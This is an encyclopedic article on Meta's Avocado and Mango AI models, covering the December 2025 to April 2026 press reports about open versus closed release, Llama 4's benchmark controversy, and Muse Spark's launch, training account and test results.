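# Meta's Avocado and Mango models: the April 2026 release plans and what became of them

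## Meta's AI models before April 2026

Avocado and Mango were internal codenames for two AI models that Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, developed in 2025 and 2026. Avocado was a large language model, a program that reads and writes text and computer code. Mango generated images and video. The press first described them in December 2025, and Meta released both in 2026, Avocado as Muse Spark and Mango as Muse Image and Muse Video. Since 2023, Meta had let outsiders download its main language models, called Llama. The codenames drew attention because Meta seemed ready to drop this policy. People with knowledge of its plans told reporters that Avocado might stay on Meta's own servers.

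### Weights, licences and "open source"

A language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and a comparatively short program uses them to work out what text should come next. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further and remove behaviour that its maker put there, and the maker cannot take the copy back. The maker of an open-weight model offers the weights for download under a licence. With a closed, or proprietary, model, the maker keeps the weights and other people use the model through an app or a programming interface. The maker can then charge for each use, watch for abuse, change the model at short notice or cut off a customer.

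Most newspapers call downloadable models "open source", and so does Meta. Its announcement of Llama 4, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), uses both "open-weight" and "our commitment to open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, rejects the label. Its October 2024 definition for AI, as The Verge Today (2024) summarised it, requires a developer to release the weights, the complete code for building and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for others to re-create it. Meta does not release Llama's training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* also raises an objection that predates the AI definition, arguing that the Llama 3 licences fail the ordinary test for open-source software, regardless of the training data.

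The problem is that Meta's licences restrict how the models can be used. Fortune (2023) highlighted the best-known restriction, in the July 2023 terms of Llama 2. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users in the month before the release had to obtain a separate licence from Meta, which shut out a few of Meta's largest competitors and almost nobody else. Llama 4 had the same threshold. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the public documents, lists further conditions. Anyone who distributes the model must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses it to train a new model and distributes the result must give that model a name beginning with "Llama". People and companies based in the European Union get no rights to Llama 4, except as end users of somebody else's product.

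Meta had never published its models' training data, so when reporters wrote in late 2025 that it might abandon open source, they meant that it might stop publishing the weights.

### How Meta trained Llama 4

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model tries to predict each next token, a word or a fragment of one, in a very large body of material, and the training software adjusts the model's weights slightly after each batch to reduce its errors. Llama 4 Maverick, the larger of the two models Meta released on April 5, 2025, was pre-trained on about 22 trillion tokens, according to *The Llama 4 Herd*. Some of them came from public Facebook and Instagram posts. The resulting base model holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a usable one by teaching it to follow instructions, reason, use tools and refuse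 harmful requests.

Meta described three rounds of post-training for Maverick. Its engineers first trained the model to imitate good answers, after removing more than half of the examples as too easy. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and the software strengthened whatever had led to high scores. They kept removing prompts that had become easy for the model, so that the remaining ones were medium to hard. The last round was a light one that used pairs of better and worse answers to fix odd cases. Meta found that too much early imitation limited what the model would try during reinforcement learning, which hurt its reasoning, coding and mathematics. Those abilities depend heavily on post-training, which matters for the later reports about Avocado because two of them describe work that had not yet reached this stage.

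Maverick also uses a design called mixture of experts, which was new to Llama at the time. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only 17 billion of them, about 4 per cent, to process any one token. Each token passes through the model's layers in turn. Every second layer contains 128 separate blocks of weights, called experts, plus a shared expert that every token uses. A small routing component also sends each token to one of the 128. The 17 billion active parameters are therefore those that every token uses, plus the one expert picked in each of those layers. The routing component picks experts token by token, and nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as law or chemistry.

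This design reduces the computation per token, which depends on the number of active parameters, but not the memory, which depends on the total because the next token may need any of the experts. Scout, the smaller Llama 4 model, also has 17 billion active parameters, but with 16 experts its total is only 109 billion, so it needs about as much arithmetic per token as Maverick and roughly a quarter of the memory. At two bytes per parameter, Scout's weights take up 218 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, they take up about 55 gigabytes and fit on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Maverick takes up 400 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs a server with eight such chips. Few people own a machine that can run a model like this, although the licence allows anyone outside its exclusions to download it.

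### Llama's rise and the reception of Llama 4

Llama was first meant to help researchers who lacked large computing centres, according to The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026). Llama 2 widened the audience to businesses, and by 2024 the series led its field. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026) rates Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, named for their billions of parameters, as state of the art among open models on release. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept their strongest models closed, which left Meta as the largest American company to let others modify its frontier models, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hybrid Superintelligence Could Shift To Mostly Closed AI Models*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, championed this approach, writing in July 2024 that open source was "quickly closing the gap" with closed models. CNBC's *From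 Llamas to Avocados* (2025) later quoted that line alongside its account of the company's change of course.

Llama 4 damaged that standing within days. Meta had advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. That score came from an "experimental chat version" that differed from the one people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, which showed long, heavily formatted replies with frequent emoticons. The experimental version had ranked second, or fifth once the site corrected for style. The standard Maverick ranked 32nd, though the gaps between neighbouring models were often marginal. LMArena's operators complained that Meta should have made it clearer that it had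 customised the model to please voters. In Meta's defence, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the name on the leaderboard included the word "Experimental" and that the rules did not specifically forbid such entries.

The other test results were mixed. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, gave Maverick 49 points on its index, later corrected to 50, against 53 for the leading open rival, V3 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, though Maverick used less than half as many active parameters. Both Meta models did poorly on long documents, although Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens at once. In a story comprehension test by the site Fiction.live, at 120,000 tokens, Scout answered 15.6 per cent of questions correctly and Maverick 28.1 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's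 head of generative AI, blamed the uneven results on hosting services that had not yet set the models up properly, and denied that Meta had trained on test questions.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, gave a harsher account. According to The Decoder, he told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit", with different models entered for different benchmarks, and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved". LeCun was leaving after a reorganisation he plainly disliked, so his account calls for some caution, but the LMArena episode supports at least part of the accusation.

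Meta had also previewed a third model, Behemoth, but had not released it. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters and nearly two trillion in total, and had served as a teacher for Maverick. In May 2025 Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that engineers were struggling to improve it substantially and that its release had slipped from June to "fall or later". Meta did not comment, and had never publicly committed to a date. In April 2026 The Next Web still described Behemoth as postponed.

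### Scale AI and Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg responded by bringing in new leaders. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale AI, which prepares and labels training data for other AI developers. The price valued Scale at about $29 billion. Its founder, Alexandr Wang, then 28, joined Meta as chief AI officer and brought a handful of engineers and researchers with him. Kan and colleagues put "investment" in quotation marks because they thought Meta was really paying for Wang and his best staff.

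Goldman (2025) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org* that by the end of that month Zuckerberg had put Meta's AI work into a new division under Wang, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The name refers to the hypothetical stage at which AI exceeds human intelligence. Meta had by then hired at least 14 researchers from competitors, most of them from OpenAI, some on pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Wang also led a smaller group within the division, TBD Lab, which worked near Zuckerberg's office and stayed off the company's internal social network. People familiar with the matter told CNBC that this group was building Avocado, and that Chris Cox, the chief product officer, had lost responsibility for the old generative AI unit because of Llama 4. In October Meta cut 600 jobs in the new division.

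CNBC reported in July 2025 that leaders of the new lab favoured a powerful proprietary model, but a Meta spokesperson said the company's "position on open source AI is unchanged". Zuckerberg was less definite that month, writing that Meta would have to be rigorous about the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

### Reports on Avocado and Mango

On December 9, 2025, CNBC reported on Avocado, citing people who were not authorized to speak. They said that many Meta employees had expected the model, a successor to Llama, before the end of the year, and that Meta now planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026. They also said it could be proprietary. A Meta spokesperson replied that training was going to plan, with "no meaningful timing changes", but did not address whether the weights would be closed. Both accounts of the timing can be true, since employees may have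 expected the model earlier than Meta had scheduled it.

CNBC's sources said Llama 4 was the main reason for the rethink. The other was that Meta's openness had helped a competitor, the Chinese company DeepSeek. Some people at Meta were upset that R1, a reasoning model DeepSeek released in early 2025, incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture. According to The Next Web, the borrowing was in a family of smaller models released with R1, some built on Llama and others on Qwen, an open-weight series from the Chinese company Alibaba.

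A day later, Bloomberg published a fuller story on the move to closed models, *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (Wagner and Griffin, 2025), which also relied on unnamed people familiar with the plans. It reported that Avocado was expected in the spring, perhaps as a closed model to which Meta could sell access, and described Wang as an advocate of closed models. It presented money as the main motive, reporting that Zuckerberg had become involved in the daily work and was steering the company towards a model that could earn revenue. It also reported that Llama 4 had disappointed both Silicon Valley and Zuckerberg. Meta had not confirmed any of this. The Next Web argued that a closed model would also help to offset Meta's spending on AI, including $600 billion committed to American infrastructure and related programmes by 2028. That is a reasonable inference from the spending, but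 it is the outlet's own analysis, and the only reason Zuckerberg had given in public was safety.

Bloomberg's sources also said that TBD Lab was training Avocado partly on the outputs of other companies' models, a method called distillation. The models were Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen, all of which have downloadable weights. If the report is right, Meta was using its rivals' open models to build one that it might keep closed, not long after some of its staff had resented DeepSeek for building on Llama. The Decoder noted that using Qwen was also awkward because Zuckerberg had earlier warned about censorship in Chinese AI. Bloomberg's report does not show how much of Avocado's ability came from distillation.

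On December 18, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was also developing Mango. Bobrowsky's article, *Meta is developing a new image and video-focused AI model codenamed Mango*, cited unnamed sources who described an internal question-and-answer session that Wang and Cox had held that day. According to The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026*, Mango would handle images and video, Avocado would handle text and be especially good at programming, and Meta planned to release both in the first half of 2026. Wang also spoke of early research into "world models", systems that learn from visual information how their surroundings behave and can plan and act on that basis. Avocado's focus on programming fits Meta's position because Llama had lagged most in coding and advanced reasoning, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Readies New AI Models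 to Take On OpenAI and Google*. The Journal's report is the closest of the December reports to an official source, since it conveys what two named executives told their staff, but it still relied on a leak, and Meta had announced neither model.

The dates in the three reports differ (first quarter, spring, first half of the year), but a March release would have fit all three.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, was the first executive to speak on the record. At a press briefing in Davos on January 21, 2026, he said that the new lab had delivered its first high-profile models for internal use that month and called them "very good". Dastin (2026), who attended for Reuters, reports in *Meta's new AI team delivered first key models internally this month* that Bosworth did not say which models they were. His remark therefore did not confirm either codename. Bosworth added that the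 technology was unfinished and that "a tremendous amount of work" generally remains after the first stage of training before people can use a model. On a call with investors the same month, Zuckerberg said the first models would be good but would matter more for the "rapid trajectory" they showed.

An internal memo leaked in February made bolder claims. It was written by Megan Fu, a product manager at Meta Superintelligence Labs, and obtained by the technology publication The Information. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* summarises it. Fu wrote that Avocado had completed pre-training, was Meta's most capable base model so far and outperformed the best freely available base models. In knowledge, visual perception and languages other than English, she wrote, it could even compete with leading models that had already gone through post-training. According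 to the memo, Avocado also used computing power ten times as efficiently as Maverick and a hundred times as efficiently as Behemoth. Behemoth was easy to beat, and these are Meta's own figures on an unreleased product, written for colleagues.

On March 12, the New York Times reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Avocado would miss its planned release that month and come out in May at the earliest. The decision was based on tests in which, according to two of those people, Avocado did better than Meta's previous model and Gemini 2.5, which Google had released a year before, but worse than Gemini 3.0, released in November. Slashdot's *Meta Delays Rollout of New AI Model After Performance Concerns* reproduces this part of the Times report. Gizmodo's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Billion-Dollar Hiring Spree Doesn’t Seem to Be Going So Great* says Avocado fell short in reasoning,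 coding and writing.

The February memo and the Times's report would both fit a strong base model whose post-training had not yet caught up. Fu's strongest comparison was with open base models, and she saw Avocado as level with finished competitors in knowledge, vision and languages. The Times's sources compared it with the best closed models in abilities that depend much more on post-training.

Reuters found some support for the delay. In *Meta Delays Avocado AI Model Debut, May License Gemini in Interim*, Rajan, Nair and Paul (2026) quoted a person familiar with the matter who also placed Avocado between the two Gemini versions and expected it in May or June. That person may have been one of the Times's three sources. No second source confirmed the Times's report that the leaders of Meta's AI division had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini from Google to run Meta's own AI products.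 The Times said they had not made a decision. Some retellings went further, and The Next Web described Gemini as powering Avocado itself, which the Times had not reported.

According to The Decoder's *Meta delays its next AI model Avocado*, the Times's sources also mentioned a next-generation model codenamed Watermelon and said Mango was still in development.

Meta neither confirmed nor denied the delay. Its spokesperson repeated Zuckerberg's comment about the trajectory and promised that people would see the results "very soon". A spokesperson had dismissed rumours of a clash between Wang and Zuckerberg as "Totally false", so the lack of a similar denial here makes the report of a missed March date more believable. Avocado came out as Muse Spark on April 8, earlier than the sources had predicted.

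## What was reported in April 2026

On April 6, two days before that release, the American news site Axios published *Scoop*, a short article that revealed Meta's plan to offer open versions of the new models. Almost all press coverage of the plan goes back to this article. Axios relied on unnamed sources without saying how many there were or where they worked, and it quoted nobody directly.

### What Axios reported

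Axios reported that Meta was about to release the first models developed by Alexandr Wang's team and planned to "eventually offer versions of those models via an open source license". It gave no date, model sizes or licence terms. "Versions" could mean the same weights a few months later, or a much smaller related model that would be far less useful to most developers.

According to the sources, before any open release Meta wanted to keep "some pieces" proprietary and make sure that the open versions did not add "new levels of safety risk". "New levels" seems to imply a comparison, perhaps with models that people could already download, but Axios did not say how Meta would measure the risk or which dangers it had in mind.

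Wang had also indicated that some of the largest new models would stay closed. Meta had said that the first family was meant to help it catch up after Llama 4, and that later models should lead the industry. The sources added that Meta knew the first models might not be "competitive across the board" with the next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, which were expected soon. Meta did expect its own models to have strengths that would appeal to consumers. Such an admission just before a launch lowers expectations, so the sources may have wanted it published.

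Other outlets interpreted Axios's sentences differently. Sherwood News' *Some of Meta's new AI models will eventually be open-source* said that Meta would open-source some of the models themselves, whereas Axios had written "versions of those models". The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* reported that the largest models would stay closed, whereas Axios had written "some of its largest". Heise's *Meta* took "open source" to refer to source code and said that Meta might go beyond its earlier practice of publishing only weights. That is probably wrong, because Meta had for years called Llama open source on the basis that its weights could be downloaded, and the Axios article does not mention source code.

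### How Avocado and Mango entered the story

Neither codename appears in the Axios article. SiliconANGLE made the connection later the same day in *Meta developing open-source versions of upcoming AI models* (2026). It mentioned earlier reports about two proprietary models, Avocado and Mango, and wrote that the open models were "presumably derived" from them.

This was a safe inference for Avocado, because it was the language model Wang's group was known to be finishing. The inference was weaker for Mango. Axios wrote of "models" in the plural but did not mention images or video, and the plural could also refer to several sizes of one language model.

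The next day, Techzine attributed the codenames to Axios, though it wrote that the open models "are believed to be" derived from Avocado and Mango. An earlier version of the Axios article could conceivably have included the names. The text seems to have changed slightly, since two outlets quote a longer version of its sentence about distributing the models widely. But SiliconANGLE probably wouldn't have written "presumably" if the names had been there. eWeek's *Meta Prepares to Launch New AI Models Under Alexandr Wang* (2026) was more careful, introducing Avocado and Mango with "Reports suggest" and crediting neither name to Axios, but a reader could still easily assume that everything in the article came from the same sources.

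SiliconANGLE also wrote that safety was reportedly one reason the open versions would lack some features, and that this "hints Avocado will be adept at generating cybersecurity-related code". It cited Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus, which had found hundreds of critical vulnerabilities in open-source projects, as an example of this ability. Both steps of this inference are doubtful. Axios had listed the proprietary pieces and the safety check together but had not said the pieces were being withheld for safety, and a safety concern could just as well involve biology or fraud. Techzine repeated the inference and added that Meta was being especially cautious about public releases in this area, which neither earlier article had reported.

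SentiSense's *Meta to Open Source Next AI Models, Shift Focus to AI*, an automated summary for investors, presents earlier guesswork as Meta's policy. According to SentiSense, the open versions of Avocado and Mango "will ship with deliberate capability gaps", including fewer parameters and omitted post-training. The summary also treats the release of Llama 4, by then a year old, as if it had just happened.

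### Three guesses about a reduced open version

SiliconANGLE said that nobody outside Meta knew which capabilities the company would leave out of the open versions. It suggested, without citing a source, that they might have fewer experts, fewer parameters or less training. These guesses assume that "pieces" meant parts of the model, but Meta might have meant the tools and software around it.

SiliconANGLE described Llama 4 Maverick as 128 neural networks, or experts, each optimised for a different set of tasks, and suggested that Meta might leave some of them out. Experts do not divide the work that neatly, so Meta could not simply delete one for hacking and publish the rest. The effects of removing some of them are harder to predict.

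Kapusuzoglu, Pryor and colleagues (2026), in *When Load-Balancing Goes Too Far*, removed a quarter of the experts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. This cut its memory use by about a quarter but hardly changed its speed, because the work per token stayed the same. The loss in accuracy depended on how they chose the experts to remove. When they ranked experts by both how often the model used them and how strong their output was, the score on a mathematics competition fell only from 77 to 73 per cent, but the score on graduate-level science questions fell from 64 to 48 per cent. When they ranked experts by frequency of use alone, the mathematics score fell to 47 per cent and the science score to 57 per cent.

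A developer who cares about only one subject can remove much more of a model. *Half the Experts, All the Code* (Jha, 2026) used mostly programming examples to decide which half of the experts to keep in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, shrinking it from 36 billion parameters to 19 billion. Its score on one set of programming problems did not measurably change, and on another it fell by 4.5 points. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.2 to 12.0 on general conversation. Both studies found that perplexity can be misleading in models cut down like this, so the rise is only a rough sign of the harm.

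In principle, Meta could instead keep conversational ability and sacrifice coding ability, but the model would still be too large for ordinary computers. Maverick with half its experts would have roughly 200 billion parameters.

Removing experts can reduce the parameter count, but training a smaller model is more common. This can reduce the arithmetic per token as well as the memory, so it is the most likely of the three to produce something that runs on a laptop. At half a byte per parameter, the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model take up 15 gigabytes.

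A smaller model generally knows less, though good training can make up for much of the difference in reasoning. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares the team's own 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with K2-V2, which has 70 billion parameters. The smaller model scored 78 per cent to K2-V2's 70 on a 2025 mathematics competition, but 58 to K2-V2's 64 on graduate-level science questions. Different teams trained the two models on different data, so the models differ in more than size.

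Meta would have to train a smaller model separately, but it could easily afford to. The first 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Meta could also distill the smaller model from the closed one. The guess that Meta would open a smaller model fits the report best, since the sources had said that some of the largest models would stay closed.

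**Omitted training steps.** Meta could also publish the base model, as it stood before post-training. It would have the same file size and need the same memory and computation per token as the post-trained model, but it would make a poor assistant. Ettinger and colleagues post-trained their base model with the three methods Meta had used for Maverick, in a different order, and saw gains at each step.

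Meta could instead leave out an earlier training step. The Olmo 3 team ended base training with a short stage on long documents, which let the model handle about 65,000 tokens at once. A version without that stage would be much weaker on long reports or large collections of code.

SiliconANGLE noted that developers often release models without post-training. Many also release the post-trained model, as the Olmo 3 team did. Alibaba released the post-trained Qwen 3 32B but not its base model.

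Skipping post-training makes little sense as a safety measure, because models also learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training. It also wouldn't hold back a capable competitor for long, because a company with enough chips and good data could do its own post-training, which took about nine of the 56 days for Olmo 3.

### Meta's reasons and the sceptics

Axios attributed several motives to Meta. Wang believed that the company could widen access to the latest AI and give developers a US-made open model. He also saw OpenAI and Anthropic turning towards governments and large businesses, while Meta was aiming at consumers and wanted its models to spread as widely as possible. Meta argued that it already reached more people than its rivals because it built AI into its free apps, WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram.

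Meta's consumer focus is a poor argument for publishing weights, because someone who asks a question in WhatsApp has no use for a file of several hundred gigabytes. At most, it explains why Meta could afford to give a model away, and even that is hard to reconcile with the December reports that the company hoped to sell access to Avocado.

The argument about developers is stronger. Gizmodo's *As Meta Flounders, It Reportedly Plans to Open Source Its New AI Models* noted that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, had recently revealed that its Composer 2 model was built on Kimi 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Training a model from scratch is expensive, so other companies will probably build on open models too, and a strong American open model would give them an alternative to the Chinese ones. Gizmodo doubted that Meta's model would be good enough.

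Axios wrote, in a passage marked as its own opinion, that the approach "increasingly looks like a hedge", in which Meta would be open enough to win over developers and closed wherever it thought its biggest models gave it an advantage.

In *Meta's "Open"-ish New AI Models*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler saw even less that was new. Siegler wrote that "eventually" was "doing a lot of work". Google and OpenAI also kept their best models closed and later released smaller, weaker ones for download, citing safety, a reason Siegler accepted as at least partly legitimate. Developers therefore already had American open models to choose from. Llama had been different because Meta published it from the start, a practice Meta now seemed ready to give up. Siegler was also unimpressed by the point about WhatsApp and Instagram, since Meta had relied on the same reach with Llama without success.

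Axios and Siegler do not disagree about the facts. Whether Siegler is right depends on how good the open version is and how long developers have to wait for it. He would be right if Meta released a small model a year later, but a model closely related to its best one within a few months would be more than he expected.

According to a daily.dev summary of an article in The New Stack, open-source specialists questioned whether the release would meet the accepted standard for open source, given the commercial restrictions in the Llama licence.

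Axios also compared Meta with Alibaba, which had "recently kept its most powerful new Qwen models proprietary". Ding (2026) reported in *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit* that Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus on April 2, its third closed model in three days. Its online shopping business was facing fierce competition, and closed models let it charge more users directly. Axios slightly overstated the change by calling it a reversal of Alibaba's open-source approach, because Alibaba Cloud (2026) promised in the Qwen3.6-Plus announcement to release selected Qwen3.6 models "in developer-friendly sizes". The model that Jha cut in half belongs to that series. Alibaba was keeping its flagship closed while publishing smaller models, much as Siegler expected Meta to do.

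### Claims that later events could test

The first six claims below come from Axios and the last three from SiliconANGLE.

1. Meta would soon release the first models from Wang's team.
2. It would "eventually" offer versions of them under an open source licence. Without a deadline, a release could confirm this, but a delay could not refute it. The licence terms would show whether "open source" meant more than downloadable weights.
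3. Meta would keep some pieces out of the open versions.
4. It would first make sure that they added no new level of safety risk. Published test results would be much better evidence of this than a statement from the company.
5. Some of the largest new models would stay closed.
6. The new models would trail the next ones from OpenAI and Anthropic in some areas but have strengths that appeal to consumers.
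7. The open versions would derive from both Avocado and Mango. An open language model alone would confirm only half of this.
8. Meta would reduce the open versions by removing experts, cutting the parameter count or skipping training steps.
9. Avocado would be good at writing code for cybersecurity.

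## Avocado is released as Muse Spark

Meta released Avocado on April 8, 2026, under the name Muse Spark. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs and the first in a new series called Muse. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026) confirmed that this was the model codenamed Avocado. Meta published two posts titled *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), one about the technology and the other, in its newsroom, about the consumer product. In the newsroom post, Meta called the model "small and fast by design" and said the next generation was already in development.

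This was the first frontier model whose weights Meta did not release, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Meta also withheld the parameter count, architecture and training data. Outsiders could test the model's performance, but they had to rely on Meta's account for most of how it was built.

### Inputs, modes and access

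Muse Spark accepts text, images and speech, and answers in text. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, wrote that it could also produce images, but Axios and Artificial Analysis list text as its only output. The model can still create visuals by writing code. In one of Meta's examples, the user supplies a picture of a coffee machine and asks for a web page that teaches people to make a latte, highlighting the relevant part of the machine at each step.

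The context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once, was 262,000 tokens. That is far less than Meta had advertised for Llama 4 Scout.

Muse Spark was also Meta's first reasoning model, meaning that it can work through a problem step by step before answering. Users of the Meta AI assistant could choose between an Instant mode for quick replies and a Thinking mode for harder questions. Meta promised a gradual rollout of a third mode, Contemplating, on its website. In this mode, several agents work on the problem separately, propose and refine solutions, and combine the results.

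Meta reported that Contemplating mode scored 58 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many academic subjects. Artificial Analysis measured 39.9 per cent in Thinking mode. The extra agents probably account for much of the difference, but different organisations ran the two tests, so the gap only roughly measures what the mode adds. Meta argues that several agents working in parallel can do more reasoning than one agent without making users wait longer. They also use more computing power in total, which may be why Meta did not give the mode to everyone at once.

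On launch day Muse Spark ran the assistant in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai. It was free, though Axios noted that Meta might limit heavy use and that the company's privacy policy put few restrictions on how it could use people's data. A "shopping mode" combined the language model with what Meta knew about users' interests. On May 12 Meta said it was bringing the model to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and Threads, and gradually to its Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses in the United States and Canada.

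Meta offered developers the programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model, only if they were selected partners in a private preview. Kahn observed that this made Muse Spark more proprietary than its rivals' closed models, since those companies sold access to theirs.

### Meta's account of the training

Meta said it had rebuilt its pre-training process over nine months, changing the architecture, optimisation and data selection. Its main evidence was a comparison with Llama 4 Maverick. Its researchers trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law to the results, a curve that predicts how performance grows with the amount of computation. Based on this curve, Meta said the recipe needed "over an order of magnitude less compute" than Maverick, or less than a tenth as much, to reach the same level of performance.

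This comparison looks at how much computation is needed to reach the same capability. Muse Spark is far more capable than Maverick, and Meta has not said how much computation it took to train, so the figure does not mean that Meta trained it with a tenth of Maverick's computation. *Life After Llama* blurs this by saying that Muse Spark matches Maverick's capabilities with less processing. The saving also applies only to training, so it does not show how much the finished model costs to run. The figure agrees with Megan Fu's February memo, but both numbers come from Meta, and nobody outside the company can repeat the comparison without the architecture and the data.

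For the reinforcement learning stage, Meta published curves showing how often the model solved a training problem in a single attempt and how often it succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can push a model towards a single approach, in which case the first rate rises while the second stalls. Meta reported that both rates kept rising, by roughly the same amount each time the number of training steps doubled. Accuracy also rose on problems held out of training.

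Long reasoning is expensive for a company that wants to serve billions of people, so Meta's training rewarded correct answers but penalized time spent thinking. On some tests, including problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model at first improved by thinking for longer. The penalty then pushed it to compress its reasoning, and it began to solve problems with far fewer tokens. After that, its solutions grew longer again and its results improved further. Meta did not say how large the penalty was, which matters because too large a penalty would teach a model to give up early on problems that need long reasoning.

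Outside measurements support the claim that the model reasons efficiently. Artificial Analysis counted 58 million output tokens when it ran its full set of tests on Muse Spark, compared with 120 million for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. But Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview used 57 million and scored higher than Muse Spark.

### Whether Meta built the model from scratch

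Wang wrote on X on launch day that "nine months ago we rebuilt our ai stack from scratch", according to a copy of the post on longform.social. Wang listed new infrastructure, a new architecture and new data pipelines. These are used to make models, so the claim is narrower than saying that Muse Spark itself was developed without drawing on earlier models.

The evidence against the broader claim is Bloomberg's December report that Meta was distilling Avocado partly from rivals' open models. Digitimes' *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development* adds that it was unclear which of Alibaba's Qwen models Meta had used. Neither of Meta's launch posts mentions these models.

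The two accounts are compatible. A company can design a new architecture, train it from random weights and still include text written by other models in the training data. The weights would then be new, but some of what the model had learned would come from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. Meta's scaling experiments are modest evidence that it had its own pre-training recipe. Without the training data, nobody outside Meta can tell how much the borrowed outputs contributed.

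### Test results

Meta ran the science, health and chart tests in the table below. Artificial Analysis, which had early access to the model, ran the others. Who ran each test matters more than usual after the LMArena episode with Llama 4.

| Test | What it measures | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 89.5% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
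| HealthBench Hard | Answers to difficult health questions | 42.8% | 40.1% | lower |
| CharXiv Reasoning | Understanding charts and figures | 86.4% | 82.8% | 80.2% |
| MMMU-Pro | Problems with images, from many subjects | 80.5% | lower | 82.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 39.9% | 41.6% | 44.7% |
| Coding Index | Weighted average of several programming tests | 47 | 57 | 56 |
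| GDPval-AA | Realistic office work, rated on a scale like that of chess | 1427 | 1676 | 1320 |

Muse Spark was close to the leaders in science and vision but clearly behind in programming. Meta acknowledged at launch that it still had work to do on coding and on long tasks that a model carries out on its own. An executive told Axios that the model was not a new state of the art but could compete on certain tasks, including those involving health and images.

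The health result deserves some caution. Meta ran the test itself, and the model beat GPT-5.4 by under three points. A good score was also to be expected, because over 1,000 physicians had helped Meta choose the model's training data on health. Strength in health does fit the company's plans. *Life After Llama* notes that health is among the most common subjects people ask AI about, and that billions of Meta's users have a camera available.

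When Artificial Analysis tested the April model's factual knowledge again in July, it found that the model seldom admitted when it did not know an answer, a weakness the launch results had not shown. The model attempted 95 per cent of the questions and had a hallucination rate of 73 per cent.

### The Artificial Analysis index

Most of the press coverage that ranked Muse Spark relied only on the Intelligence Index, a score that the firm Artificial Analysis calculates from a model's results on a fixed set of tests. In April there were ten tests, covering subjects such as science, programming and office tasks. Muse Spark scored 52, which put Meta in fourth place behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, which both scored 57, and Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 53. Meta's earlier models, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, scored 18 and 13.

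Part of this leap came from reasoning. Muse Spark reasoned before answering, as its rivals already did, while the Llama 4 models answered immediately. Artificial Analysis describes 18 as Maverick's score at the time of release, but it had given the model about 50 points in April 2025, so the 18 must come from a later and harder version of the index.

Artificial Analysis has kept changing its tests, so the score of the April version of Muse Spark has fallen even though the model did not get worse. It had dropped from 52 to 43 by July, and the firm's *Muse Spark Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* now lists an estimate of 31. Scores from different dates cannot be compared, and a score of 52 means little without the names of the models tested alongside Muse Spark.

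The index also doesn't show how uneven the results in the table above are. The ten-point gap between Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 on coding would have mattered to a programmer choosing a model in April, but not to someone who wanted to ask about a photograph.

### The March fears and the reception

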